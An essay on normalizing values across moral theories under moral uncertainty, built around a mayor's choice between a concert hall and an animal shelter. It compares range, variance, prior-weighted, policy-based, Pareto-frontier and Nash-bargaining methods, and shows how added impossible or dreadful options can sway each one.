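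Peitler and Schlag's set of all possible alternatives is somewhat narrower. They call the four deaths in the kindergarten example possible in the sense of conceivable, but add that these alternatives could be on the menu in a different situation. That condition would exclude a perpetual-motion machine, though it might not exclude X, since someone can always describe a situation in which a city has a colony on Mars.

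### A list that somebody supplies

One could instead ask someone to state which outcomes are relevant. Peitler and Schlag explain that Yves Sprumont's 2019 model works this way. The model combines the preferences of people who disagree about probabilities as well as values. The economist Philippe Mongin proved in the 1990s that when people disagree about both, society cannot generally respect unanimous preferences and also maximize expected utility. Sprumont relaxes the requirement that society be fully rational, and lets its preferences depend on a reference set of relevant outcomes.

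The reference set is an input to the model, and Sprumont's axioms don't specify what belongs in it. Peitler and Schlag note that it can't simply be the menu, because it contains outcomes and a menu contains acts. Their objection about handpicking arises because the axioms leave this choice open, so the mayor's adviser could just include X.

This objection is most serious if the planner can change the set for each decision. If the council had to adopt one set for all its future decisions, the adviser would have less freedom. Including X would reduce theory 2's influence over the bequest, but also over later decisions in which the adviser might want theory 2 to prevail. A fixed set wouldn't deter someone who always wants animals to count for less, and it would give everyone a strong interest in the meeting at which the council adopts it.

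### Weighting options by a prior over menus

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose weighting the options on the list by probability. They start from the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the credences she has before any evidence, and ask how likely she was to face each menu of options. An outlandish option then stays on the list but may count for very little.

Suppose first that all the options go into one pooled list, with X having a weight of m and the hall and the shelter sharing the rest equally. Under variance normalization, the ratio of theory 2's standard deviation to theory 1's is

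s₂ / s₁ = √(1 + 361m)

If X has 1% of the weight, the ratio is about 2.15 and the hall wins by 0.80 to 0.56. At 0.1%, the ratio is only 1.17 and the shelter wins by 1.03 to 0.80. The decision switches from the shelter to the hall when X's weight rises above about 0.35%.

The number 361 depends on how bad X is, because it equals 4 × 9.5², where 9.5 is the distance on theory 2 from X to the midpoint between the hall and the shelter. An adviser who can't give X more weight can therefore make X worse instead. An X worth −18 on theory 2 is enough to get the hall built if its weight is 0.1%, but it would have to be worth about −560 if its weight were one in a million.

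Range normalization over the same pooled list provides no protection, because the range includes the worst entry however little weight it has. Theory 2's range is 10 whether X has 1% of the weight or a billionth, and X is removed only if its weight is exactly zero.

There is another way to use the prior, which is to calculate each theory's spread on every menu separately and then average the results. Suppose the hall and the shelter are on every menu, and X is also on 1% of them. Theory 2 has a range of 1 on most menus and 10 on the rest, so its average range is

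0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09

Theory 1's average range is 1, and the shelter wins. The table compares pooling with averaging for these menus. Its last column shows how often X must appear before the hall wins.

| Method | Theory 2's spread ÷ theory 1's | Winner | Share of menus on which X must appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of the pooled list | 10 | Hall | Any share above zero |
| Average of each menu's range | 1.09 | Shelter | 5.6% |
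| Standard deviation of the pooled list | 1.67 | Hall | 0.7% |
| Square root of the average variance | 1.34 | Shelter | 1.6% |

Pooling and averaging can thus lead to opposite decisions from the same prior. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say their preferred method equalizes the expected range or variance across menus, which is averaging. But the formula in their voting-power theorem compares every pair of options, weighted by how often each one appears on menus, which amounts to pooling. X affects averaging less than pooling, but extreme values can still distort the result. Under the averaged range, the hall wins once X's badness on theory 2 multiplied by its share of menus exceeds 0.5, so an X worth −900 is enough if it appears on more than one menu in 1,800.

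Any method of this kind also depends on where the prior comes from. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that if there are no objective constraints on priors, a person's prior is a brute psychological fact. Two mayors with the same moral credences and evidence could then make opposite decisions about the bequest because one started out thinking menus with Martian animals were more likely than the other did.

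Either mayor would also find it very hard to work out what the prior implies. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that broad methods are difficult to use, but reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, not giving people a procedure to follow. This reply is reasonable for a theory of rational choice, but it is less helpful to a mayor who must justify a decision in public, since nobody else can check the prior, and an adviser can always suggest that it gave X a weight of 1% instead of 0.1%.

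### Policies that are really available

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* avoids this problem by listing only the policies an agent can follow and giving each its expected utility. The fuller version of this work, by Armstrong and others, allows the list used for normalization to be larger than the set of available options. The post makes the two the same, which keeps X out because an outcome that no policy can bring about does not affect any policy's expected utility.

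Now suppose that one policy does have some chance of producing X. The city could pay a rocket company to try to establish vast, miserable herds on Mars. With probability q the company succeeds and the city can afford only the smaller hall. Otherwise the company refunds the money and the city builds the full-sized one. On theory 2, this policy has an expected value of

q × (−9) + (1 − q) × 0 = −9q

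The best policy on theory 2 is the shelter, worth 1, so theory 2's range is 1 + 9q. Theory 1's range is still 1. Under range normalization, the hall therefore wins only if 9q is more than 0.5, so q must be above about 5.6%. With a 1% chance of success, the shelter wins by 0.55 to 0.40. With a 10% chance, the hall wins by 0.40 to 0.32.

The threshold of 5.6% is the same as for the averaged range because range normalization over policies also averages the menus' ranges when chance alone determines which menu the agent will face. The best policy on a theory picks the best option from every menu, and the worst policy picks the worst, so the gap between their expected values is the average of the menus' ranges. The only difference is that this average uses the agent's present probabilities instead of a fundamental prior.

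The policy approach therefore gives one consistent scale for a whole series of decisions. If the mayor expects to choose between two of P, Q and R, with each pair equally likely, all three theories have the same range over policies. R then scores highest and P lowest whichever pair comes up, so there is no cycle.

Using policies also means that the adviser can bring in X only by naming something the city could do and estimating its chance of success. Engineers can dispute an estimate of 6%, but there is no obvious expert on whether an impossible outcome is relevant. The required q also depends on the policy's details. If the rocket company's failure left the city with the shelter instead of the hall, the policy's expected value on theory 2 would be 1 − 10q, and q would have to exceed 15%.

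But even a very unlikely outcome can change the decision if it is bad enough. For example, a policy might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of an outcome worth −1,000 on theory 2, and otherwise lead to the hall. That policy gives theory 2 a range of 2, which is enough for the hall to win. A city could adopt many policies that have a small chance of a terrible result, and nobody knows the exact odds.

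The scale can also change as the city uses up its options. Poisoning the dogs is still an available policy, so theory 2's range is 10 unless something else excludes that policy.

### The Pareto frontier

Nobody would choose the dog-poisoning policy, because the hall is better on both theories. Gonczarowski and Segev derive a rule that ignores such options when setting the scale. It uses the Pareto frontier, which consists of the options and lotteries that nothing else dominates. An option or lottery dominates another if it is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one.

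They were looking for a measure of how far an option falls short of the best one for society, with numbers that one can compare between different decisions. Translated from people to moral theories, the August 2026 version of their paper assumes six axioms about this measure, which they call social inefficiency:

- An option that is at least as good as another on every theory is no more inefficient, and is less so if it is better on some theory.
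- Exchanging the values of two theories makes no difference.
- A lottery's inefficiency is the average inefficiency of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
- Removing options doesn't change the differences in inefficiency between those that remain, as long as each theory's best value and its worst value among undominated options stay the same.
- Combining several separate copies of a decision, each with its own copy of the theories, doesn't change these differences either.
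- Some option has an inefficiency of zero.

Gonczarowski and Segev call the fourth axiom IIA, but it concerns removing options, so it is closer to a weak form of menu independence. They prove that only one measure satisfies all six axioms, apart from the choice of unit. This measure sets each theory's worst value on the frontier at 0 and its best at 1, then averages across theories. An option's inefficiency is the gap between its average and the highest average of any option.

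The axioms treat all individuals equally, so the mayor can again count theory 1 as two individuals and theory 2 as three. If the hall and the shelter are the only options, both are on the frontier and each theory's range is 1. The hall's average is 0.4 and the shelter's is 0.6, so the hall has an inefficiency of 0.2 and the shelter has none.

Adding X changes neither number. The hall dominates X, so X is off the frontier and doesn't affect the scale. X still gets a score of its own, which is

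0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−9) = −5.2

This is far below zero because X is much worse on theory 2 than anything on the frontier. The same calculation applies to poisoning the dogs, so the council's ban on it would no longer affect what the city builds. Gonczarowski and Segev prove that dominated alternatives never change the other options' scores, which answers Arrow's complaint about range normalization. It also means a model doesn't need an outcome in which everybody dies to set the bottom of the scale.

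The adviser can get around this by making the imaginary concert hall slightly larger instead of smaller. Suppose this new impossible outcome is worth 1.01 on theory 1 and −9 on theory 2. Nothing dominates it, because it is now the best outcome on theory 1. Theory 1's range over the frontier is then 1.01 and theory 2's is 10, and the real hall beats the shelter by 0.94 to 0.60. If the new outcome were worth exactly 1 on theory 1, the real hall would dominate it and the shelter would win. The decision can therefore depend on a difference of 0.01 in the value of an imaginary hall. The fourth axiom doesn't prevent this, because the new outcome changes theory 1's best value and theory 2's worst undominated value.

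Frontier normalization also has a weakness that ordinary range normalization does not, because adding an outcome can reduce a theory's range over the frontier. Suppose someone adds an outcome that the bequest could never pay for, a shelter with a small concert room. It is worth 0.4 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2, so it dominates the original shelter and replaces it on the frontier. Theory 1's values on the frontier now run from 0.4 to 1, so its range falls to 0.6. Its gap between the hall and the original shelter then grows to 1.67, and the hall wins by 0.67 to 0.60.

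Adding the shelter with a concert room would not affect ordinary range normalization, because its values lie within the existing range on both theories. People are also more likely to list it than suffering herds on Mars, because planners often start from what they would build if they had more money. Here the addition counts against the original shelter, even though the added option is a better shelter.

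Both problems disappear if the list contains only available policies, because the city can't bring about either the larger hall with suffering herds or the shelter with a concert room. Using only the frontier of available policies therefore excludes impossible outcomes, as well as dreadful policies that are worse on every theory than another available policy. But it keeps dreadful policies that are best on some theory. If poisoning the dogs left enough money for a slightly larger concert hall, that policy would be on the frontier and would count in full.

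Gonczarowski and Segev leave out cases in which some theory is indifferent between all the options on the frontier. This happens, for instance, if one option is strictly better than all the others on every theory. The right choice is then obvious, but the frontier provides no scale for ranking the other options.

The table compares the lists. The percentages come from the bequest example.

| List | What it blocks | What it lets through | What it costs |
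|---|---|---|---|
| Present menu | Every impossible outcome | Dreadful options that are available | Differences in stakes between decisions don't count, and choices can form a cycle |
| Everything conceivable | Additions, but only once the list is complete | X, and anything else that people imagine | Nobody can write the list, and some theories have no best or worst outcome on it |
| Supplied set of relevant outcomes | Whatever the supplier leaves out | Whatever the supplier puts in | Everyone has to trust the supplier |
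| One list pooled by a prior | Under variance, X at a weight below 0.35%; under range, only outcomes with zero weight | More extreme outcomes at smaller weights | Nobody else can check the prior |
| Average of each menu's range | X, if it is on fewer than 5.6% of menus | More extreme outcomes on rarer menus | The prior is just as hard to check |
| Available policies, with range | Outcomes that no policy can bring about | Dreadful available policies, and remote risks if they are bad enough | Someone has to identify the extreme policies and estimate their results |
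| Pareto frontier of a given list | X, and anything else that a listed option dominates | Impossible outcomes that are best on some theory or dominate a real option | Tiny changes in value can reverse the decision |

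## What to do when you learn that an outcome was never possible

A list of available policies leaves out whatever the decision-maker knows to be impossible, but people sometimes learn late that an outcome is impossible. Suppose the mayor normalizes over available policies and thinks the rocket company has a 10% chance of putting miserable herds on Mars, which is enough for the concert hall to win. A week before building starts, engineers prove that the company's plan could never have worked. The shelter wins if the mayor now resets the scale, but if the mayor keeps the old one, the city builds the hall because of herds that were never possible.

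The commenter who objected to impossible outcomes also saw a serious argument against setting the scale again, though doing so seems obviously right. A rule that respects unanimity among the theories has to fix their weights before anyone knows what is possible, and keep them whatever people learn later.

### A plan for two menus

Imagine someone with a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories who will face one of two menus. Both menus are equally likely.

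| Menu | Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A₁ | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | B₁ | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | X₁ | 0 | −45 |
| 2 | A₂ | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | B₂ | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | X₂ | −45 | 0 |

Suppose this person waits to see the menu and then applies range normalization to it. On menu 1, theory 1 has a range of 1 and theory 2 has a range of 50. A₁'s lead under theory 1 counts as 1 and B₁'s lead under theory 2 counts as 5/50 = 0.1, so A₁ wins. Menu 2 reverses the theories' roles, so B₂ wins. Each theory gets 1 on one menu and 0 on the other, for an expected value of 0.5.

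Choosing B₁ and A₂ instead would yield, under each theory, a value of 5 on one menu and 0 on the other, or 2.5 in expectation. Before the menu appears, both theories therefore rank this plan higher. Rescaling selects the option a theory ranks higher on the menu where the options differ little in value under that theory, and the option it ranks lower on the menu where they differ a lot.

An agent who uses fixed weights never makes this mistake. Let w₁ and w₂ be how much a point on each theory counts, with the same values on both menus. The table shows each plan's expected value and which weights lead the agent to choose it.

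| Plan | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Chosen when w₁/w₂ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ and A₂ | 3 | 0 | Above 5 |
| B₁ and A₂ | 2.5 | 2.5 | Between 0.2 and 5 |
| B₁ and B₂ | 0 | 3 | Below 0.2 |
| A₁ and B₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | Never |

A₁ wins on menu 1 only if w₁ is more than five times w₂, and B₂ wins on menu 2 only if w₂ is more than five times w₁. These conditions can't both hold. Variance normalization within each menu also picks A₁ and B₂, so switching to that measure of spread doesn't help. Without X₁ and X₂, range normalization would make each menu a tie. Adding these two dreadful options makes the wrong option win on each menu, although nobody would choose either X₁ or X₂.

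### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem generalizes this result. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, writes its conclusion as

u₀(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b

where u₀ is the overall value of an option and u₁ to uₙ are its values for the individuals, or here the theories. Besides the standard axioms of choice under risk, the theorem assumes a unanimity condition, which economists call a Pareto condition and which comes in several strengths. In the weakest version, if every theory is indifferent between two options, so is the overall ranking. This already implies a weighted sum, but some of the weights could be negative. If the overall ranking also never places an option below another that is no better on any theory, no weight is negative. If it must prefer an option that is better on some theory and worse on none, every weight is positive.

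A graph shows why the sum has to be linear. Each option is a point, with its value on theory 1 along one axis and its value on theory 2 along the other. By the weakest unanimity condition, two options at the same point have the same overall value. A coin toss between two options lies halfway between their points, and its overall value must be halfway between theirs. If we draw overall value as height above the graph, the surface must therefore be a plane, and the weights are its slopes along the two axes.

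A plane has the same slopes everywhere. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) states that the same weights "apply regardless of state and policy". If the options are plans for every menu that might come up, the weights can't depend on which menu actually comes up.

Respecting unanimity only approximately doesn't allow much departure from a weighted sum. Nascimento considers overall rankings that may go against a unanimous preference by at most ε on the overall scale. The values of any such ranking still differ from some weighted sum by at most ε/2.

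Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the overall ranking obeys the axioms of choice under risk. Someone torn between several theories may have no such ranking. In the forum post *A fungibility theorem*, Nisan presents a version without this assumption and credits it to Stuart Armstrong. It concerns a person with several values, such as their family's welfare, the survival of civilization and the welfare of all mammals. Today this person chooses a policy that specifies what to do for the rest of their life after every possible series of observations. If no other policy does better on one value without doing worse on another, the chosen policy maximizes a weighted sum of the values, with fixed, nonnegative weights.

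The proof uses the same kind of plot. Because the person can also pick between policies at random, the points for all the policies form a region without dents. A straight line can touch this region at any undominated point without cutting through it, and the line's slope gives the rate at which the person should trade one value for another. The plan of B₁ and A₂ is at a corner, where lines of many slopes can do this, so any ratio of weights between 0.2 and 5 leads to that plan.

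Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, objected that a procedure could choose an undominated option from every menu and still need different weights for different menus. Nisan answered that someone with probabilities for the menus they might face is really making one big decision, and that such a procedure will generally be dominated when judged as a plan for all the menus. In the two-menu case, A₁ and B₂ are each undominated on their own menus, but the plan of choosing both is dominated. Dai replied that the right weights would still depend on those probabilities. He also pointed out that finding the weights may require already knowing the best policy, in which case they would not help anyone choose it.

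### What unanimity leaves open

The unanimity argument is a reason against setting a new scale every time the menu changes, but it does not determine which fixed weights to use. In the two-menu case, weights in a ratio of 100 to 1 satisfy unanimity as well as equal weights do, even though the 100 to 1 weights give theory 2 nothing.

The argument also provides no reason to let an outcome influence the scale if it had zero probability from the start. Such an outcome adds nothing to the expected value of any policy, so it can't affect whether the theories unanimously prefer one policy to another. X is such an outcome if the mayor was always certain that the city could not put herds on Mars. But the argument doesn't rule out letting X influence the scale. An adviser who persuaded the mayor to fix the weights with X on the list, and never to change them, would have rigged every later decision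 without violating unanimity.

A change of scale also doesn't always leave both theories worse off. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the herds are possible, and that the mayor will build the hall if they are and the shelter if they aren't. The expected value of this plan is 0.1 on theory 1 and 0.9 on theory 2. Always building the hall gives 1 and 0, and always building the shelter gives 0 and 1. No plan is better than the mayor's on one theory without being worse on the other, because each theory's gap in value between the hall and the shelter is the same whether or not the herds are possible. Rescaling leaves both theories worse off only when their relative stakes differ from one situation to another and the mayor follows each theory where it has comparatively little at stake. This will often happen to a mayor who makes many decisions, but it doesn't happen with the bequest alone.

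Some philosophers reject the unanimity condition itself. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) imagine that Teresa can treat two children who are about to go blind. One medicine would leave both considerably impaired, which is worth 0.8 to each. The other would give one child excellent vision, worth 1, and leave the other severely impaired, worth 0.65, and each child is equally likely to get the better result. The second medicine is worth 0.825 to each child in expectation, so under the unanimity condition she should choose it. But Teresa cares about inequality, and if she knew which child would lose out, she would choose the first medicine, whichever child it was. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose the first medicine now, because it is irrational to go against a ranking that one knows one would rightly hold with full information.

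This principle could also support rescaling. Someone who rescales knows that they will rank A₁ above B₁ if menu 1 comes up and B₂ above A₂ if menu 2 does, so it seems they should plan for A₁ and B₂. But the principle applies only if those later rankings are right. Teresa's ranking is right because the child who does worse has a special claim on her, whereas the preference for A₁ over B₁ arises because X₁ is dreadful on theory 2, which is no reason to care less about B₁. Even someone who wanted to protect whichever theory does worse would have no reason to prefer A₁, since each option scores 0 on one of the theories.

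### Learning the size of the universe

Fixed weights also have a drawback, which Wei Dai raised in the discussion of *best utility normalisation method to date*. Suppose a person normalizes while unsure how large the universe is, and then finds out. They will put almost all their effort into total utilitarianism if the universe is larger than they expected, and almost none if it is smaller.

Some invented numbers show how extreme this can be. Suppose the person has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in a theory that cares only about keeping promises. The gap between the best and worst policies for promises is 1 whatever the size of the universe. For total wellbeing, it is 1 in a small universe and 1,000,000 in a large one, because far more people could live there. If the large universe has a probability of 1%, total utilitarianism's range over policies is

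0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1 ≈ 10,001

After we divide by this number, everything at stake for total utilitarianism counts for about 100 if the universe is large and about 0.0001 if it is small. Everything at stake for the promise-keeping theory counts for 1 in both cases.

Before the person knows the size of the universe, this is a good bargain by the standards of both theories. Total utilitarianism has little influence in a small universe, where following it would achieve little, and controls the person's choices in a large one, where following it would achieve an enormous amount. The promise-keeping theory guides their choices 99% of the time. The bargain is harder to accept once the person learns that the universe is small. From then on they will all but ignore total utilitarianism, though they find it as plausible as ever. Somebody else who never considered a large universe gives the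 two theories equal influence. These two people now agree about every fact and have the same moral credences, but they act differently because one of them once thought the universe might be large.

Like the herds on Mars, the large universe reduces a theory's influence over real decisions even after everyone has ruled that universe out. The person might reasonably ask why they should keep to the bargain when everything total utilitarianism stood to gain from it was in a universe that doesn't exist. Unanimous agreement beforehand is a reason to adopt a plan. The case for following it afterwards also requires the premise that people should stick to plans that were best when they made them, or even to plans they would have made if they had thought of it.

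Armstrong admitted that range normalization is "completely time-inconsistent" and concluded that one should do it only once, at a specific time. Dai replied that people would then almost certainly regret having done it, which suggested that something was wrong with the idea. Dai preferred to keep options open for as long as possible. Armstrong answered that any method based on differences in expected future value has this feature. In his example, one utility function can gain or lose a whole point within the next day, and after that no action changes it by more than a ten-billionth of a point. Another gives a full point for doing the same thing every day for ten years, and nothing otherwise. The two have similar ranges today, but in two days the first will have almost no range left, so normalizing then would inflate its tiny remaining differences until they mattered as much as the second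 function's full point.

### A separate scale for each hypothesis

Armstrong's first response to the universe problem was to normalize separately for each possible size. Let g(x) be the amount by which a theory's best policy beats some standard policy if the universe has size x, and let P(x) be the probability of that size. The ordinary method divides the theory's values by a single number,

N = Σ P(x)g(x)

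whereas the new one divides them by g(x) for whichever size x turns out to be correct. With range normalization, the standard policy is the worst one. In the example above, total utilitarianism's values are then divided by 1 in the small universe and by 1,000,000 in the large one, so the full range counts for 1 in both. Learning the size of the universe no longer changes the theory's influence.

Armstrong saw at once that this was flawed, because dividing by a different number for each size and then averaging does not give the same result as averaging first and then dividing by N. A unit of wellbeing now counts a million times as much in the small universe as in the large one, whereas total utilitarianism counts every unit equally. Suppose one policy would add 1,000 units of wellbeing if the universe is large, and another would add 1 unit if it is small. The first is worth 0.01 × 1,000 =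 10 units in expectation and the second 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. With a separate scale for each size, the scores become 0.00001 and 0.99, so the second policy ranks higher. This would happen even if the person were certain of total utilitarianism, which ranks the first policy higher.

The method also brings back the original problem when the hypotheses concern which menu will come up. Normalizing separately for each hypothesis is then the same as rescaling within each menu, which leads to A₁ and B₂. A method that keeps a theory's influence constant across hypotheses can't also give it less influence under one in exchange for more under another. Armstrong asked whether there was an obvious improvement but didn't answer the question.

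### Whose probabilities, and from what date

If the weights are to stay fixed, someone has to supply the probabilities behind them. This is fairly simple for a single person, who can use their own probabilities for every moral theory, because the theories don't usually include predictions about Mars. When the values belong to different people, those people may also disagree about the facts, and then fixed weights are no longer right.

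Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, explain why with the example of a robot that must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Splitting the cake gives each person 20. If the robot instead plans to give a red cake to Alice and a green cake to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan. No fixed weights can produce it. Critch and Russell prove that an undominated plan must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to what the robot has observed. If the weights start equal, seeing a red cake changes their ratio to nine to one in Alice's favour. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, their relative weights would never change, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

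Under this rule, learning that an outcome is impossible can also change the weights, but not for the same reason as under rescaling. Suppose the mayor represents two groups of residents, with a weight of 0.4 for those who want the hall and 0.6 for those who want the shelter. The hall's supporters thought the chance of animals on Mars was 10%, and the shelter's supporters thought it was 50%. When a probe finds none, the weights become 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the city builds the hall. How much the Martian animals would have suffered makes no difference. The shelter's supporters lose influence because they made a worse prediction, so in effect they lost a bet. Many people would find this an odd way to settle a dispute about animal shelters. The unanimity behind it is also weak, because it exists only while at least one side is wrong about the probabilities.

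A single decision-maker still has to choose which date's beliefs should set the weights. An addendum to *A fungibility theorem* concedes that a policy that looks undominated today may not have looked that way yesterday, and that it isn't clear whether to use current or earlier beliefs. Suppose the mayor would have given the herds plan a 20% chance of success before studying any astronomy, gave it 2% on taking office, and gives it zero now. With weights set by the beliefs from before the astronomy lessons, the hall wins by 0.40 to 0.21. With those from taking office, the shelter wins by 0.51 to 0.40, and with today's, it wins by 0.60 to 0.40.

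Normalizing at an earlier date extends the argument from unanimity to more decisions, but it also includes more outcomes that the mayor has since ruled out. Moving the date back as far as possible leads to the fundamental prior that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use to weight options. Armstrong was unimpressed by the idea of normalizing at some idealized past time, behind a sort of veil of ignorance, because one would still have to choose or invent that time.

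The date on which the mayor fixes the weights matters even if no new facts come in. Suppose theory 1 halves the value of a benefit for every year of waiting, and theory 2 doesn't discount the future. Under theory 1, a benefit ten years from now counts for about a thousandth of its full value if the mayor fixes the weights today, but counts in full if the mayor waits ten years to fix them.

A similar difficulty comes up in the ethics of chance. Someone who wants people to have equal prospects may toss a coin to decide who gets a prize. Once the coin has landed, their prospects are unequal again, which seems to call for another toss, and so on. *Assessing risky social situations* reports a solution by the economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal: compute expected utilities at only one relevant time, and let later decisions depend on what has already happened. This works well for a coin toss,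 where the obvious time to choose is just before the toss, but someone unsure about morality has no similarly obvious time to choose.

### Outcomes nobody had thought of

Even the earliest beliefs don't cover an outcome that the decision-maker had never imagined. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin study agents who commit to a plan and then think of a new possibility. They worry that AI systems might rush into commitments before thinking of everything relevant. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to the plan, whereas an open-minded agent asks what probability the possibility should have had at the start and switches to the plan that would have been best given that probability.

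They illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Alice's opponent can predict what she will do and will swerve if she is going to drive on, so she plans to drive on no matter what. Then the opponent fails to swerve, and it occurs to Alice for the first time that some drivers are crazy and never swerve. Crashing is ten times as bad for her as swerving, so her plan was a mistake if the prior probability of a crazy opponent should have been more than 10%. An open-minded Alice now swerves. But a sane opponent who foresees this can drive straight at her to make her think of that possibility. Macé and colleagues prefer open-mindedness anyway, because resisting this trick would require sticking to plans that look bad by one's current standards.

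The mayor's adviser can use the same trick. Suppose the mayor had never thought about animals on Mars until the adviser mentioned them. A closed-minded mayor ignores X, and the city builds the shelter. An open-minded mayor asks how likely a successful herds plan should have seemed before anyone knew anything about Mars. If the answer is 10%, the city builds the hall. This is stranger than Alice's change of plan, because her opponent may really be crazy, whereas the mayor knows that the herds are impossible, and X's influence comes from a probability that nobody ever held.

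The mayor could admit new outcomes only if they might still happen. This would keep out X but let in, say, a newly discovered disease that threatens the city's animals. The policy seems sensible, but it treats outcomes differently depending on when the mayor thought of them. If the mayor had imagined the herds early on and ruled them out later, fixed weights would still reflect them.

Another response is to reserve some probability from the start for a catch-all, "something I haven't thought of". In a forum discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, one of its authors agreed that Alice should do this and that it might prevent some bad commitments. But it doesn't tell her what to do once she thinks of the crazy driver specifically. Normalization raises a further problem. The catch-all has a probability but no definite value on any theory, so nobody can say how far it would widen theory 2's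 range.

In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, the philosopher Chloé de Canson defends catch-alls against the common view that they are defective, and argues that ordinary Bayesian reasoning handles new possibilities well. The mayor could apply this by treating each new outcome as a newly named part of the catch-all. Its probability then has to come out of what the mayor had already set aside for the catch-all. If that was 1%, the adviser can't claim a 10% chance for the herds, and theory 2's range rises to 1.09 at most, so the mayor builds the shelter. But this limits only the outcome's probability, so a 1% chance of an outcome worth less than −50 on theory 2 would still get the hall built.

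## Bargaining and other ways to set the scale

Every method described so far divides a theory's values by their spread over some list, so anyone who can change the list can try to change the result. Economists who study bargaining combine people's preferences without dividing by a spread. We can apply their work to moral uncertainty by imagining that each theory has a representative who cares only about what that theory values, and that the mayor does whatever the representatives would agree on.

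### The Nash solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both gain from an agreement. The disagreement point is what happens if they don't reach one. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains over this point.

In one of Nash's examples, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill's net gain is 12 on his own utility scale, and Jack's is 5 on his. Nash's solution selects this trade because the product of their gains, 60, is the largest of any trade. Doubling all of Bill's utilities would double the product for every trade and leave the selection unchanged, so the solution doesn't require a common unit.

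Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, adapt this to moral theories by using credences as exponents. If d₁ and d₂ are the values of the disagreement point on the two theories, the rule is to maximize

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂

Unlike under My Favorite Theory, dividing a theory into identical copies makes no difference, because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents.

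Suppose the mayor can choose by lottery, with a probability λ of building the concert hall (A) and 1 − λ of building the shelter (B). If the disagreement point is worth 0 on both theories, the mayor should maximize

λ^0.4 × (1 − λ)^0.6

which is largest when λ is 0.4. The mayor should therefore hold a lottery that gives the hall a 40% chance and the shelter a 60% chance.

Adding X, the smaller hall with suffering herds on Mars, changes nothing. No representative would propose X, because A is better on both theories, and bargaining uses no scale that X could affect. Adding the option of poisoning the city's stray dogs has no effect either, even though the city could do it. An impossible outcome worth 0.5 on theory 1 and 10 on theory 2 would be a very attractive agreement, but nobody can carry it out, and the best lottery over the real options is still 40/60.

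Nash's independence axiom guarantees part of this. If people would choose an agreement from a large set, they should also choose it from any subset that still contains it. Nash argued that two people who consider a bargain fair should be willing to rule out other bargains in advance.

Impossible outcomes appear in the proof that Nash's axioms lead to this solution. We choose units so that the agreement with the largest product gives each person a gain of 1. No available agreement can then give them a total gain of more than 2, because a lottery between it and the first agreement could have a product above 1. We then add imaginary agreements, none with a total above 2, until the set is symmetrical between the two people. In this larger set, each person must get 1, because the solution must be symmetrical and must not waste possible gains. The independence axiom lets us remove the imaginary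 agreements without changing the solution.

The Nash solution provides this protection, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that it violates one of the standard axioms of choice under risk. Peitler and Schlag's impossibility result concerns only rules that obey those axioms. In the mayor's case, the Nash solution ranks the hall and the shelter equally, because each gives one theory no gain and so has a product of zero. Under the standard axioms, a lottery between two equally good options is as good as either. But the 40/60 lottery has a product of about 0.51, so the Nash solution ranks it above both.

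### The disagreement point

A bargaining solution can still be described in terms of effective weights. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* classes it as a "collective" normalization, meaning that each theory's scale depends on the other theories and their credences. Near the Nash solution s, a theory's effective weight is

w = p / (u(s) − d)

which is its credence divided by its gain from the agreement. In the mayor's case, the weights are 0.4/0.4 and 0.6/0.6, so they are equal and the hall and the shelter tie. The gain has taken the place of the spread, and it depends on the disagreement point.

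When people bargain, there is often a fact about what will happen if they walk away. There is no such fact about moral theories, so someone has to choose a disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several candidates. One combines the worst value on each theory, even if no single option is that bad on all of them. With X on the list, this point is worth 0 on theory 1 and −9 on theory 2, and the mayor should maximize

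λ^0.4 × (10 − λ)^0.6

This keeps rising until λ reaches 4, but a probability can't exceed 1, so the best choice is to build the hall for certain. Theory 2 gains 9 from the hall and would gain only 10 from the shelter, whereas theory 1 gains nothing from the shelter. An X worth −0.25 on theory 2 is enough to give the hall an even chance, and one worth −1.5 makes it certain. If the mayor's credence in theory 2 were 0.99, it would take an X worth −99 to make the hall certain, almost the same as under range normalization.

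Restricting the list to the Pareto frontier helps, as it does with range normalization. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Abdullah runs a grant programme and is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. There are four applications:

| Application | All creatures | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
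| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals for migraine research | −50 | 0 |

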